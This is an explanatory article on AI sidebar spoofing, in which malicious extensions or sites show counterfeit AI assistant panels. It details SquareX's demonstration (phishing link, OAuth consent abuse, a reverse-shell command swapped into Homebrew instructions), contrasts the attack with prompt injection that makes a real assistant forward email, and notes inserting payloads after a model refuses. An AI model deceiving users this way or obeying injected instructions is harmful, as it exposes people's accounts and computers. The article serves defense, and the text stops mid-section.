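# AI sidebar spoofing: fake assistants placed in AI browsers by malicious extensions

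## AI sidebars, browser extensions and what each can do

In AI sidebar spoofing, a malicious browser extension (an add-on the user has installed) shows a fake copy of the panel where the user normally talks to the browser's AI assistant. When the user types a question, the attacker's software answers it, and the answer may include a harmful link or command. The browser security firm SquareX disclosed the attack in October 2025 with a demonstration on Comet, the browser of the AI search company Perplexity. What an attacker can do with the fake panel, and whether a careful user could spot it, depend mostly on what people expect the real panel to do and which parts of the browser window an extension can draw.

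### What an AI sidebar does

An AI browser, sometimes called an agentic browser, has a built-in assistant that reads web pages and can act on them for the user. The AI sidebar is the panel beside the page where the user talks to that assistant. In the simplest case, the user asks for the main points of a long article and reads the answer without leaving the page. Comet can also evaluate pages, search the web for what the user needs, and connect to Gmail and Google Calendar (Zick, *Comet Download*, 2025). Because of those connections, even a simple question can involve private material.

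Atlas, which OpenAI launched for Mac computers on 21 October 2025, worked similarly. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* describes an "Ask ChatGPT" sidebar for questions about the page, plus an agent mode for paying subscribers in which the model carried out tasks itself. OpenAI's demonstration showed a "take control" button and a red "stop" button for interrupting the agent. Users could also choose whether to be logged into their accounts. A logged-out agent can access roughly what any visitor to a site can, but an agent logged into an email account can also read and send mail.

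Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains how "auto browse", the agent mode of the Gemini assistant in Chrome, acts on web pages. The user describes a task in the panel, reviews Gemini's plan and clicks a start button. Gemini then scrolls, clicks and types in its own tab. If a site needs a login, Google Password Manager can fill it in with the user's permission, without passing the password to Gemini. Gemini is supposed to ask for confirmation before it sends messages or submits forms, and it may hand the task back for steps such as finalizing a payment, accepting terms of service or creating an account. Google warns that these safeguards do not cover every risk, and it holds the user responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases.

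These handovers are sensible precautions, but people who use such a panel every day probably get used to its requests to approve a step, sign in or finish a purchase themselves. A counterfeit panel that made the same requests would not seem unusual.

### Which products matter now

Atlas no longer exists. OpenAI gave users about 30 days' notice that the browser would stop working on 9 August 2026, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. The company moved the agent functions into the ChatGPT desktop app and directed people who wanted help inside Chrome to a ChatGPT extension or sidebar. The extension runs ChatGPT in Chrome's own sidebar, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Atlas browser after just eight months* (2026). Findings about Atlas therefore concern a discontinued product, though the ChatGPT panel is still available in Chrome.

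Perplexity is still developing Comet and released a new version for iPhones in October 2026 (Cubbins, *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*, 2026). A month earlier, it annoyed paying subscribers by requiring "Computer" credits for Comet's browser control, the part that acts on pages (Cubbins, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*, 2026). Users without credits are left mainly with a panel that answers questions, which is easier to imitate than browser control. Perplexity also faces a class action over whether Comet's setting for access to browsing history works as it should (Chen, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, 30 November 2026).

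Gemini in Chrome probably has the most potential users of these assistants, given Chrome's dominant share of the browser market. In January 2026, Google moved Gemini into a side panel and introduced auto browse for paying subscribers in the United States (Google, *The new era of browsing*). Desktop users in the UK got the panel in July, behind an "Ask Gemini" button at the top right of the window (Gangwar, 2026, *Gemini in Chrome is expanding to even more desktop users*). Android users in the US followed in August (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*). In October, Google brought Gemini in Chrome to Android phones in India and auto browse to desktops there (Cubbins, 2026, *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Android in India*).

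Microsoft has done the same with Copilot, the assistant in its Edge browser. In May 2026 it retired a separate "Copilot Mode" and made the features part of ordinary Edge, as Jungco reported in *Microsoft Retires ‘Copilot Mode’ as Edge Gets Built-In AI Tools* (2026). Copilot can now compare information across several open tabs, on desktop and on phones, according to Microsoft's *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile* (2026). In late October the Copilot sidebar stopped working for many users during a migration that Microsoft had not announced, and WinFuture's *Copilot-Ausfall in Edge* (2026) warned that chats and settings could be unavailable for several days. Because genuine panels sometimes malfunction without explanation, strange behavior is weak evidence that a panel is fake.

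Claude in Chrome, from the AI company Anthropic, is an extension that paying customers install from the Chrome Web Store and open by clicking an icon in the toolbar. It does not run in other browsers or on phones. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, Claude can click links, type and fill in forms using the logins the user already has. Strictly speaking, neither Claude in Chrome nor the new ChatGPT extension makes Chrome an AI browser, since neither is built in, but the user sees much the same thing, a panel next to the page with a box to type in. Because genuine assistants can also be extensions, users cannot assume that any assistant from an extension is suspect.

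### What an extension may do

The rules below are Chrome's. They also matter for Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas because both browsers are built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

Every extension comes with a manifest, a file in which the developer declares what the extension needs. Some of these declarations trigger a warning that the user has to accept at installation, but a few of the more harmless ones do not. Chromium's *Extension Permissions* describes the storage permission, which lets an extension save data such as the user's preferences, as relatively harmless and explains that it has no warning.

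Host permission is more powerful. It lets an extension read and change pages on the sites its developer lists, which can range from a single newspaper's site to every site on the web. According to Google's documentation on declaring permissions, the extension can also insert its own code into those pages at any time. With further permissions, it can read a site's cookies (the small files that, among other things, keep a user logged in) and monitor network traffic to the site.

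Many extensions need much less access. A tool for one site needs access only to that site. The activeTab permission gives an extension temporary access to the current tab after the user clicks it or takes a similar action, and Chrome withdraws that access when the user closes the tab or moves to another page. Users can also withhold access to sites that an extension has requested. However, a grammar checker or password manager has a good reason to run wherever its user types. Users can judge how much an extension could do from its access to all sites, but they can infer very little about what its developer intends.

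The permissions a user grants at installation also carry over to later versions of the extension, even if the code changes. Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle* describes how Chrome checks for new versions at startup and every few hours, and installs them automatically once the extension is idle. If a new version asks for more access than the user has granted, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. But Chrome decides this by comparing the warning messages for the old and new permissions, so an extension that already had access to all sites can use that access very differently after an update without triggering a new prompt. Users who have already granted a permission also see no second prompt if the developer removes it in one version and restores it in the next.

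Extensions read and change web pages through content scripts, which Google's documentation describes as code that runs in the context of a page and works through the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's internal, editable representation of the page. Chrome keeps a content script's variables separate from the page's to prevent conflicts, an arrangement called an isolated world, but the script and the page share the same DOM. A content script can therefore read the text of an email on screen, change a word in it, or add or remove a button. It can also add a box with a logo, a text field and a conversation. It can pass what the user types to the rest of the extension, which can exchange data with a server and send back an answer for the script to display.

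### The page and the window around it

All of this happens inside the page area, where the website appears. The browser itself draws the tabs, address bar, toolbar and genuine sidebar. These are outside the page's DOM, so a content script cannot redraw them.

Google shows several of its auto browse signals in the browser's own interface. 9to5Google (2026) reported at the feature's launch that while Gemini is working, its tab has a badge with a cursor and a sparkle, and Chrome shows a notice at the top right of the window. A content script cannot add either one to the browser's interface. Chrome also puts a glow around the tab, which seems to be a weaker signal because a script could presumably draw something similar just inside the edge of the page.

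Software enforces this boundary strictly, but users can hardly see it. If a script draws a panel along the right-hand edge of the page, the panel sits next to where a genuine sidebar would open, and nothing on the screen shows that it is still part of the website. SquareX's demonstration relied on this. Drawing a panel inside a page is not suspicious in itself. Google's *Design a superior user experience with the new Side Panel API* (2023) noted that many developers had already built sidebar-like features into their extensions. Google offered the new API partly so that they would not have to inject content into web pages.

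Chrome's Side Panel API, available since Chrome 114, lets an extension open its own panel beside the page. The extension needs the `sidePanel` permission but no host permission, so it can show a chat window there without asking for access to any website. For honest developers and their users, this is better than drawing over pages because it requires less access and triggers fewer warnings.

Google's *chrome.sidePanel* describes how Chrome labels these panels. In the side panel menu, Chrome's built-in panels come first, and each extension's panel appears with that extension's icon. If the developer hasn't supplied an icon, Chrome shows a placeholder with the first letter of the extension's name. The label connects the panel to an extension but doesn't prove who made it, because the developer chooses both the name and the icon. A user who sees a well-known assistant's logo in the menu still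 has to check which extension it belongs to.

An extension may open its side panel only in response to a user action, which should at least stop panels from appearing without one. But a click on a button that the extension's own content script has added to the page also counts as a user action.

A false assistant could appear either inside the page or in the browser's side panel. A panel inside the page needs access to the page, and the browser doesn't label it. One in the side panel doesn't need that access but must show the extension's icon in the menu.

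### Deceiving the user and deceiving the model

Writing on the security of AI browsers deals mostly with prompt injection, which is easy to confuse with sidebar spoofing. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions where an AI model will read them, so that the model follows them. Suppose a user asks the genuine assistant to go through the morning's email, and one message contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward other messages to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the attacker has deceived the model, and the user, who made a reasonable request, may never see what went wrong.

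A spoofed sidebar deceives the user rather than the real assistant, which never receives the user's question. For example, a user might ask the sidebar where to reset a password. The fake assistant replies with a link to a copy of the real login page, and the user types the password there.

Anthropic and Google both advertise protections against prompt injection that work on the genuine assistant's behavior. Anthropic runs a separate check that compares what Claude is about to do with what the user asked for, and blocks actions that do not match. Google restricts Gemini to sites and actions relevant to the task. Neither measure applies when a counterfeit panel persuades a person to click a link or paste a command, because the genuine assistant takes no action. Both become relevant if an extension takes control of the genuine assistant instead of imitating it, because the real model then carries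 out the attacker's wishes.

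## How SquareX's fake sidebar worked

SquareX wrote a malicious extension, installed it in Comet and used it to show a copy of Comet's assistant. The copy could converse normally because a real language model supplied the answers. The extension changed an answer only when an attacker could exploit the question. SquareX published its findings on 16 October 2025, according to SC Media's *AI browser risks demonstrated by PoC sidebar spoofing attack*. It put out a press release a week later, two days after OpenAI launched Atlas.

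### Getting the extension installed

The attacker first needs an extension in the victim's browser. According to CyberInsider, they can disguise a malicious extension as something useful, compromise an existing extension, or acquire one that already has users. SquareX used a disguise. Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing*, from November 2025, reproduces a screenshot in which the extension appears in Comet's list as "AI Marketing Tool". A fake password manager would also work, and its request for access to every page would seem plausible.

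An attacker would probably do better to compromise or buy an existing extension than to use a disguised one, because the victims have already installed it and accepted its permissions. If the extension could already change pages on all sites, the attacker could add a fake sidebar in an automatic update without triggering a new permission prompt. The published accounts of the demonstration describe only the disguised extension, though.

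The extension needs the storage permission and host permission for the sites where the panel should appear. SquareX rightly points out that popular extensions such as Grammarly and password managers ask for the same permissions, so a list of permissions will not reveal the attack. Kaspersky makes the stronger claim that no extension works without access to every site, which is wrong.

Press accounts do not explain what the extension stores, but one obvious candidate is the conversation. A panel drawn inside a web page disappears when the user moves to another page, so the extension has to redraw it each time, and a chat window that was empty after every click would look odd.

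### Answering the questions

When the user opens a new tab, the extension injects JavaScript that draws the fake sidebar in the page, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers at Risk*. The extension sends any question typed there to a language model the attacker has chosen, and Comet's own assistant takes no part. SquareX used Google's Gemini, and Kaspersky thinks ChatGPT would probably have worked just as well. The attacker therefore doesn't have to build a chatbot, and most of the answers will be about as good as the real ones.

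SecurityWeek quotes SquareX as saying that the extension detects requests for certain kinds of instructions and manipulates the response. SC Media reports that the attacker controls the model's settings and its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), so the model could write the harmful answer itself. An attacker can combine the two methods. A model can recognize a question about selling cryptocurrency however the user phrases it, while a list of keywords would miss some phrasings. If a commercial model refused to write something plainly malicious, the extension could insert the false link or command afterwards.

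All other questions get ordinary answers. SquareX explains in its press release, reprinted in CPO Magazine's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Attack* (2025), that the extension can stay dormant in this way until a user's prompt offers an opportunity. This makes it hard to catch by testing, because a suspicious user who asks a few questions gets sensible replies, as does a store reviewer who spends an hour with the extension. Meanwhile, the ordinary user has weeks of good experience with the panel before getting a harmful answer. An attacker could also alter a single answer and then stop, leaving the victim unable to reproduce it.

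However, the fake panel can be detected even when its answers are genuine. Someone who examines the extension's behavior could see from the first day that a marketing tool is drawing a copy of Comet's assistant on every page and sending whatever the user types to Gemini, even if the question is only about the weather. The attacker could delay detection by adding the panel in a later update.

### A login page for Binance

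In SquareX's first scenario, the user asks how to sell cryptocurrency held at Binance, a large exchange. The fake sidebar gives convincing instructions, but the login link leads to a site the attacker controls, with a login form that looks almost exactly like Binance's. Kaspersky gives the site's misspelled domain name as "binacee".

The user has to click the link and enter a username, a password and, if the account needs one, a two-factor code. The attacker then logs in to the real account and can take the funds. Two-factor codes normally expire quickly, so the attacker has to use the code almost immediately. If the exchange asks for a fresh code before a withdrawal, the attacker has to trick the user a second time. The user can still stop the attack by reading the address bar carefully before typing anything.

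### An app that asks for Gmail and Google Drive

The second scenario is consent phishing, in which the attacker tricks the user into granting a malicious app access to an account through the provider's real permission page. It relies on OAuth, the standard that lets an app use an account at another company without needing the account's password. When the user asks the sidebar to recommend a file-sharing site, it suggests one that the attacker runs. The site's landing page immediately prompts the user to sign in with Google.

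The login page that comes next is Google's own, so checking the address would only reassure the user. Two-factor authentication doesn't help either, because the user completes it with the real Google. The danger comes after login, when an app called "share-sync-pro" requests full access to the user's Gmail and Google Drive, which the user has to grant by clicking "Allow". Asking for Drive access is fairly natural for a file-sharing service, but the request for Gmail should make people suspicious.

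According to Kaspersky, the attacker can read the victim's email and settings, write and send messages from the victim's address, and view and download everything in Google Drive. Access to the mailbox also lets the attacker get into other services linked to that address. Removing the extension does not end the app's access, which the user has to withdraw in the Google account.

### A command for installing Homebrew

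In the third scenario, a user asks the fake sidebar how to install Homebrew, a tool for installing software on a Mac. People normally install Homebrew by pasting a command into the terminal, the window for typing commands to the computer. The sidebar gives correct instructions until the last step, where it replaces the real command with one that opens a reverse shell. A reverse shell is a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

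According to CyberInsider, SquareX encoded the false command in base64, a format that turns readable text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A user can't easily see what the encoded command does. Many people couldn't judge the genuine Homebrew command either.

The user has to copy the command, paste it into the terminal and run it. The attacker can then steal data, monitor what the user does and install ransomware, according to *AI Sidebar Spoofing*, SquareX's product page on the attack. The page also describes persistent access to the "entire machine", which overstates what the command alone achieves. A reverse shell normally has only the rights of the user who started it, and it ends when the connection does. To keep access, the attacker would have to use the shell to install something that outlasts the connection.

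According to SC Media, SquareX also suggested a variant in which the sidebar could tell the user to install malicious software packages and say that Homebrew depends on them. This might be harder to notice than an encoded command, since every line would look like a normal installation step and only a package name would be wrong.

### What the panel adds to a malicious extension

An extension that can read and change every page is dangerous even without a fake sidebar. Its content script runs in the pages the user visits, so it could presumably read a password typed into the real Binance site or change a link in search results. The fake sidebar makes the Binance theft easier, but an attacker could probably do it without one.

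The file-sharing scenario gives the attacker more access. A content script can read the messages the victim has open, but permission from Google covers the whole mailbox and keeps working when the victim's browser is closed.

The Homebrew scenario is the best reason to take the attack seriously. A content script works inside web pages and cannot run commands in the terminal, so the attacker needs the user to run the command for them. A trusted assistant answering the user's own question is a very good way to get them to do it.

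Someone sending phishing emails must invent a reason for writing and hope it fits the recipient, but users of a fake sidebar say what they are about to do and expect a link or a command in return. They also give the attacker every question they ask, including those the attacker answers honestly. SquareX's three scenarios do not list this as a benefit to the attacker, but people tell assistants a good deal about their work and health, and an attacker could collect all of it without altering any answers.

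### Fake sidebars without an extension

SecurityWeek reports that, according to SquareX, an attacker can also build the fake sidebar into a website. Visitors don't have to install anything or grant any permission, so even strict company controls on browser extensions don't protect employees from this version.

The website version of the fake sidebar exists only on the attacker's site, so the attacker has to bring people there, and they have to ask a question the attacker can exploit before they leave. An extension can show its panel on any site it has access to, day after day, which is why SecurityWeek considers it the more significant threat. The website version probably works best when it targets a specific kind of request. For example, a site that claims to offer help with a particular program would attract visitors who already want installation instructions.

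### What happens to the genuine sidebar

Press accounts disagree about where the fake panel sits. TechRadar's *OpenAI's shiny new Atlas browser might have some serious security shortcomings*, which credits the news site BleepingComputer, places it "above the genuine interface", where it captures what the user does. CyberInsider describes "replacing" the sidebar. SquareX's product page does not give the panel's position.

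If the fake is an ordinary panel drawn by a content script, neither description can be literally right, because the script can't alter the browser's interface outside the page. The fake could look entirely normal while the genuine sidebar is closed, but if the user opens the genuine one, the two panels should appear side by side.

For the same reason, the script cannot intercept a click on the assistant's button in the browser's toolbar. A user who always opens the assistant with that button would get the genuine one. The fake therefore seems to depend on being open already, as in SecurityWeek's account, where the extension creates the panel when the victim opens a tab. An assistant that appears without a click might make some users suspicious, but others would assume they had left it open or that an update had changed the browser.

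SquareX claims that there is "no visual and workflow difference" between the fake and the real sidebar. The visual claim is plausible, and Kaspersky also found the two strikingly similar, but the workflow claim is doubtful. In all three scenarios, the user asks for advice and then acts on it personally. Comet's real assistant can also operate web pages and connect to the user's Gmail and calendar, and the published accounts don't describe the fake doing either. Someone who asked the fake about tomorrow's appointments would presumably get an excuse or an invented answer. The imitation is convincing for the how-to questions SquareX chose, but SquareX has not shown that it would go unnoticed during a day of normal use by someone who relies on the assistant to carry out tasks.

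### Which browsers SquareX tested

SquareX ran the full demonstration on Comet. For the other browsers, its product page and its press release give different lists:

| Browser | Product page (SquareX) | Press release (CPO Magazine) |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | Used for the demonstration | Main example of an AI browser |
| Atlas | Listed, with no details of a test | Absent |
| Brave | Tested, attack possible | Only an example of a browser with AI features |
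| Edge | Tested, attack possible | "Equally vulnerable" |
| Firefox | Tested, attack possible | "Equally vulnerable" |
| Safari | Absent | "Equally vulnerable" |

The press release and the product page both list Edge and Firefox as vulnerable. Safari appears only in the press release. Brave appears on the product page, and SecurityWeek also lists it as susceptible. Neither the press release nor the product page describes what SquareX did in each browser, so "possible" might mean that the researchers repeated all three scenarios, or only that they got a panel to appear.

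Atlas was not part of SquareX's original research, but SquareX found it vulnerable in early testing, according to SiliconANGLE's *SquareX warns of ‘AI Sidebar Spoofing’ attacks targeting AI browsers* (2025). That article appeared on 23 October, about two days after Atlas launched, so the testing can't have lasted longer than that. Kaspersky later wrote that everything in its description of Comet also applied to Atlas. This is reasonable for the basic technique, since both browsers accept the same kind of extension, but the published accounts do not establish that SquareX tested every scenario in Atlas.

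Chrome is missing from both lists. The attack very probably works there, because Comet shares Chrome's underlying code. But Gemini's side panel arrived three months after SquareX published, so we can't tell from the tests how convincing a fake version would be. Microsoft has also changed Copilot in Edge since then.

### How strong the evidence is

SquareX sells protection against this kind of attack. Its product is a browser extension, which it markets to businesses as a way to detect malicious extensions and phishing sites. The SquareX page that describes the three scenarios also offers companies a free audit of their installed extensions and lists the product's features. In the press release, SquareX calls it "absolutely critical" that businesses analyze extensions while they run and warn users about malicious instructions, both of which its product is meant to do. The security company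 Zscaler (2026) announced on 5 February that it had acquired SquareX. The price was undisclosed, according to SecurityWeek's *Zscaler Acquires Browser Security Firm SquareX*. Kaspersky, whose account of the attack is the most detailed in the press, also sells security software and recommends its own password manager in that account.

This is normal in security research and no reason to think that SquareX faked the demonstration. The technique relies mostly on ordinary extension capabilities, since a content script can add a chat box to a page and an extension can exchange text with a language model. Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam similarly said in Enterprise Security Tech's *AI Browsers Atlas and Comet Found Vulnerable to Sidebar Spoofing Attacks* (2025) that the spoof exploits trust in the interface and doesn't need a conventional software flaw. Hempel also tied the danger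 to AI agents acting on the user's behalf, which fits the demonstration less well because the user takes the harmful action in all three scenarios.

Much less evidence supports SquareX's claims about users. The company calls its copies "pixel-perfect", and its chief executive, Vivek Ramachandran, warned that people "blindly follow" AI-generated instructions. But the published accounts report no study in which people used the fake sidebar, so there is no figure for how many would notice it was fake, click the link, grant the access or run the command.

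For the attack to succeed, the user must also install the extension or already have it, use the fake panel instead of the real one, ask about one of the attacker's chosen topics, and then follow the answer. SecurityWeek notes that this requires a lot of interaction from the victim. An attacker with only a handful of installations could wait a long time, but if the extension had a million users, only a tiny fraction of them would need to ask about cryptocurrency in a given week.

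SquareX installed the extension itself, so the demonstration did not test whether a store would accept it. In November 2025, Kaspersky described the attack as "only theoretical", evidently meaning that nobody had yet caught a criminal using it. But Kaspersky also thought users were very likely to install such an extension, and cited its own earlier report on 57 suspicious Chrome extensions with six million installations in total.

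## Vendor responses and the defenses available

### What the browser makers said

SquareX told Perplexity about the spoofing attack before publishing it on 16 October 2025 but had received no response by then, according to SC Media. On 23 October, SquareX told SecurityWeek that it had reported its findings to both Perplexity and OpenAI. OpenAI had little time to react because its Atlas browser was so new.

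Neither company appears to have publicly responded to the spoofing findings since then or announced a fix. The accounts of the disclosure don't mention any report to Microsoft, Brave or Mozilla (the maker of Firefox), although SquareX said their browsers were vulnerable too. Browser makers may still have made changes without announcing them, as Perplexity did a month later after a different SquareX finding.

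Perplexity may have referred to the spoofing research during that later dispute. Its spokesperson Jesse Dwyer said SquareX was presenting false research for the second time and that Perplexity had disproved the first as well, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*. But the published statement doesn't identify the earlier research or explain what was wrong with it, so it can't count as a reply to the sidebar demonstration.

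A complete fix would be difficult because blocking extensions from adding visual elements to web pages would also break grammar checkers and password managers.

### Why Atlas's safeguards don't stop the attack

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the browser's agent can't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or access other apps or the computer's files. On certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, it pauses to make sure the user is watching. Users can also run it while logged out of their accounts.

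These limits reduce the damage if the agent makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it. OpenAI mentions them alongside a warning about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and emails, and admits its safeguards won't stop every such attack. It doesn't present the limits as protection against a fake sidebar.

The limits on the agent don't apply in SquareX's scenarios because the agent does nothing. The user opens the fake Binance page, so the agent has no occasion to pause. The user also logs in to Google and clicks "Allow", so the agent's logged-out mode is irrelevant. Blocking the agent from opening the terminal doesn't stop the user from opening it.

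The last limit may make the fake more believable. The genuine Atlas agent couldn't install software, so it would presumably have answered a question about Homebrew by giving the user a command to paste, as the fake does. OpenAI has since shut down Atlas, but the same problem arises with any assistant whose safeguards cover only its own actions.

### The dispute over Comet's MCP interface

In November 2025, SquareX published a separate finding about how Comet's own components use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. This finding did not involve a fake sidebar.

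Comet came with two built-in extensions that users could not disable or see in the extension list. The Analytics extension processed browser data, and the Agentic extension carried out the assistant's tasks. SquareX found that the Agentic extension could use an MCP interface to run commands on the user's computer, which browsers normally prevent. Both extensions communicated only with Perplexity's sites, so an attacker would have needed a flaw in one of those sites, a way to interfere with the network connection, access to Perplexity's systems, or a way to replace one of the extensions.

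SquareX demonstrated the last of these in *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*. Its researchers gave a malicious extension the identity of the Analytics extension and manually loaded it in place of the original. The fake extension inserted a script into a Perplexity page, and the script passed a command to the Agentic extension, which ran ransomware.

SquareX said it notified Perplexity on 4 November and had received no reply when it published on 19 November, according to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity's Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*. Perplexity then disabled the interface in an unannounced update. A spokesperson acknowledged the change but called it a precaution.

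Perplexity otherwise rejected the report. In SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*, the company called it "fake security research" and said any risk came from "humans being phished and convinced to manually load malware". It pointed out that the researchers had turned on developer mode and installed the malicious extension themselves. It also said SquareX's bug report was a link to a document it couldn't open, and that SquareX never answered its requests for access.

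SquareX replied that replacing the extension was only one way to reach the interface, and that it chose this method because it didn't require breaking into Perplexity. Its real objection was to how much power the interface had over the computer. TechRadar reported SquareX's claim that three outside researchers had repeated the attack.

Perplexity was right that the demonstration required unusual steps from the user, and few people would take them by accident. But the interface may still have been unsafe, because a flaw in one of Perplexity's sites could have exposed it without those steps. Perplexity also said users had to approve local MCP tools and confirm any further commands, while SquareX said its ransomware ran without a prompt. The update closed this route but didn't resolve the conflict between the two accounts.

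It did nothing about sidebar spoofing, where the user runs the command. Perplexity's point about human error applies less strongly to spoofing, because the victim doesn't need developer mode, and an extension with common permissions from an official store would be enough.

### Would a mark on the genuine sidebar help?

TechRadar urged browser makers to add "interface integrity checks", without explaining how these would work. A simple version would be a visible mark on the genuine sidebar, such as a badge or a colored border. An extension could copy the mark unless the browser put it outside the page, as Chrome does with Gemini's badge, or used something personal, such as a picture the user has chosen. In both cases the user would still have to notice that the fake sidebar lacked the mark.

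An older experiment suggests that many wouldn't. *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007) tested a similar imitation, in which a web page displays what looks like a separate browser window. The fake window had its own address bar and a lock icon that opened false certificate details. Users could drag it, but only within the page.

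The researchers asked 27 people to get to know the real websites of PayPal and Bank of the West, and then to classify 12 sites as legitimate or fraudulent. They also tested Internet Explorer 7's green address bar, which appeared on the sites of companies whose identity a certificate authority had checked. One group saw the green bar and read part of the browser's help file about it, a second saw it without explanation, and a control group didn't see it.

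Overall, 63% of participants judged the picture-in-picture fakes legitimate. The green bar didn't help people recognize the fakes, and nobody in the group that saw it without an explanation reported using it. The group that read the help file did worse against these fakes than the control group. The researchers attributed this to the file's description of phishing warnings, from which several participants concluded that a page without a warning must be safe. With only 27 people in three groups, this result may not replicate, but it's a good reason to test any instructions that come with a new mark.

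Only three people identified all three picture-in-picture fakes. Two had tried features the fake window lacked, such as right-clicking, and the third distrusted every pop-up window. This suggests that users may learn more by asking a sidebar to do something a copy probably can't do, such as operate a page, than by studying its appearance. But a fake could still show an error message that attributes the failure to a temporary fault.

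The participants used a browser from 2006, so the percentages don't apply to today's sidebars. They also knew they were looking for fakes. Someone asking an assistant about Homebrew has no such warning, and would probably give less attention to a mark.

A much larger and more recent experiment measured what people did when they weren't looking for fakes. In *Phishing Attacks against Password Manager Browser Extensions*, Anliker, Lain and Capkun built web pages that imitated locked password managers. These are closely comparable to AI sidebars because most password manager extensions show their panels on top of the web page, where a website can easily copy them. Among the 29,800 participants in the phishing simulation, the researchers detected just over 400 cases of someone using one of the selected password managers. More than 30% of these users, and 58% for one manager, typed in the master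 password that unlocks all their others.

Unlocking a password manager is quick and routine, so these figures probably overstate how many people would run a terminal command on a fake assistant's instructions. But they do show that a copied panel can deceive a large share of people who use the real one.

A warning might work better than a mark, because the user doesn't have to remember to look for it. A browser could warn when an extension draws something that closely resembles the built-in sidebar. An attacker could keep adjusting the copy until the warning stopped appearing, but each adjustment might make the copy less convincing.

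### How the defenses compare

SC Media reports that SquareX advised organizations to restrict and audit their employees' extensions, and to block phishing sites and risky requests for account access. Kaspersky advised individuals to use a password manager and check commands, among other measures. The table shows what each defense could do in the three scenarios.

| Defense | False Binance login | Access to Gmail and Drive | False Homebrew command |
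|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-extension list | Blocks unapproved extensions | Blocks unapproved extensions | Blocks unapproved extensions |
| Permission review | Little help | Little help | Little help |
| Monitoring of extension behavior | May detect the fake panel | May detect the fake panel | May detect the fake panel |
| Phishing and OAuth blocking | Works if the blocker recognizes the site | Works if policy forbids the app | No help |
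| Password manager | Doesn't offer the password | No help | No help |
| Checking commands | No help | No help | Works if the user spots the change |

An approved-extension list is the strongest of these for a company, because it stops the attack before a fake panel can appear. An employee couldn't install SquareX's "AI Marketing Tool" unless an administrator had allowed it. The list fails if an attacker takes over an extension that is already on it. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung et al., 2026) cites two such attacks. One turned harmless extensions malicious and affected at least 3.2 million users, and the other, the Cyberhaven breach, involved extensions with 2.6 million users. Companies therefore have to keep checking extensions after approving them. Most home users have no administrator to keep such a list.

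Reviewing permissions is a much weaker defense, because the fake sidebar asks for the same access as many popular extensions. Extensions that ask for less can also be harmful. Ryu and colleagues built one that needed access only to the clipboard, the ChatGPT page and the attacker's server to tamper with code from ChatGPT. Reviewing permissions can still limit the damage. If a user allows an extension to run on only one site, it can't draw a fake sidebar on others.

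Kaspersky also recommends reading user reviews before installing anything. Reviews may expose a crude scam, but a fake sidebar that usually gives good answers could collect good reviews. An attacker who buys a popular extension also gets its old reviews.

The monitoring that SquareX recommends and sells could catch an approved extension that later turns malicious. But legitimate AI extensions also draw panels and send text to language models, so a strict monitor would flag many of them by mistake, and loosening it could let the attack through. The published accounts of SquareX's research don't include figures for how often its product catches a fake sidebar or wrongly flags a real tool.

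Phishing protection can work well once it recognizes a site. In the experiment by Jackson and colleagues, lookalike web addresses fooled participants 48% of the time without a warning and 11% with one. No one accepted the site that the browser blocked outright. But recognizing a site early enough is difficult. A fake sidebar can show a new phishing link only to users who ask about Binance, so fewer people see and report the site than if the attacker had sent the link in a mass email.

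Phishing protection does less in the file-sharing scenario because the login page is Google's own. A more useful defense is a company policy that denies powerful OAuth permissions to unapproved apps, so that clicking "Allow" doesn't give the app access to the mailbox. The policy fails if the company has approved the app or doesn't control the account, as with an employee's personal Gmail.

A password manager helps mainly with the Binance scenario. It compares the site's address with the one it has saved, and won't offer the Binance password on "binacee", however good the copy looks. Kaspersky, which recommends its own product for this, rightly treats the lack of an offer as a warning sign. But some users will assume the manager has malfunctioned, and they can still copy the password by hand. In the file-sharing scenario, the manager may fill in the Google password as usual, which is correct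 but could make the request seem safer.

The last protection against the false Homebrew command is the user's own check. Kaspersky suggests pasting an unfamiliar command into a search engine in a different, non-AI browser to find out what it does. Switching browsers is sensible because the malicious extension could alter the search results in the first one. A search may find nothing useful about an encoded command, but Homebrew is so widely used that the lack of useful results should itself make the user suspicious.

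Ryu and colleagues tested how well people check what an assistant gives them. They asked 13 participants to write two short Python programs with ChatGPT's help, one to store website comments and one to encrypt text. When a participant copied code from the genuine ChatGPT page, a malicious extension replaced it with a flawed version from another language model. Ten of the 13 submitted programs with both planted flaws. One participant noticed something strange about the pasted text and submitted clean code, but thought the text was left over from the previous participant.

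The participants in the wider study were mostly graduate students with security training, and they had no time limit. But the group was small, and a subtle flaw in a program is harder to see than a command that looks nothing like the usual one. The experiment also shows that reading the answer in the panel isn't enough, because an extension can change the text as the user copies it. It's safer to copy the command from Homebrew's official website, using a browser without extensions.

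## Fake assistants in extension stores and takeovers of genuine ones

SquareX loaded its malicious extension into its own browser. In late 2025, unknown attackers got two comparable extensions into the Chrome Web Store, where people downloaded them more than 900,000 times.

### Two AI sidebars that copied conversations

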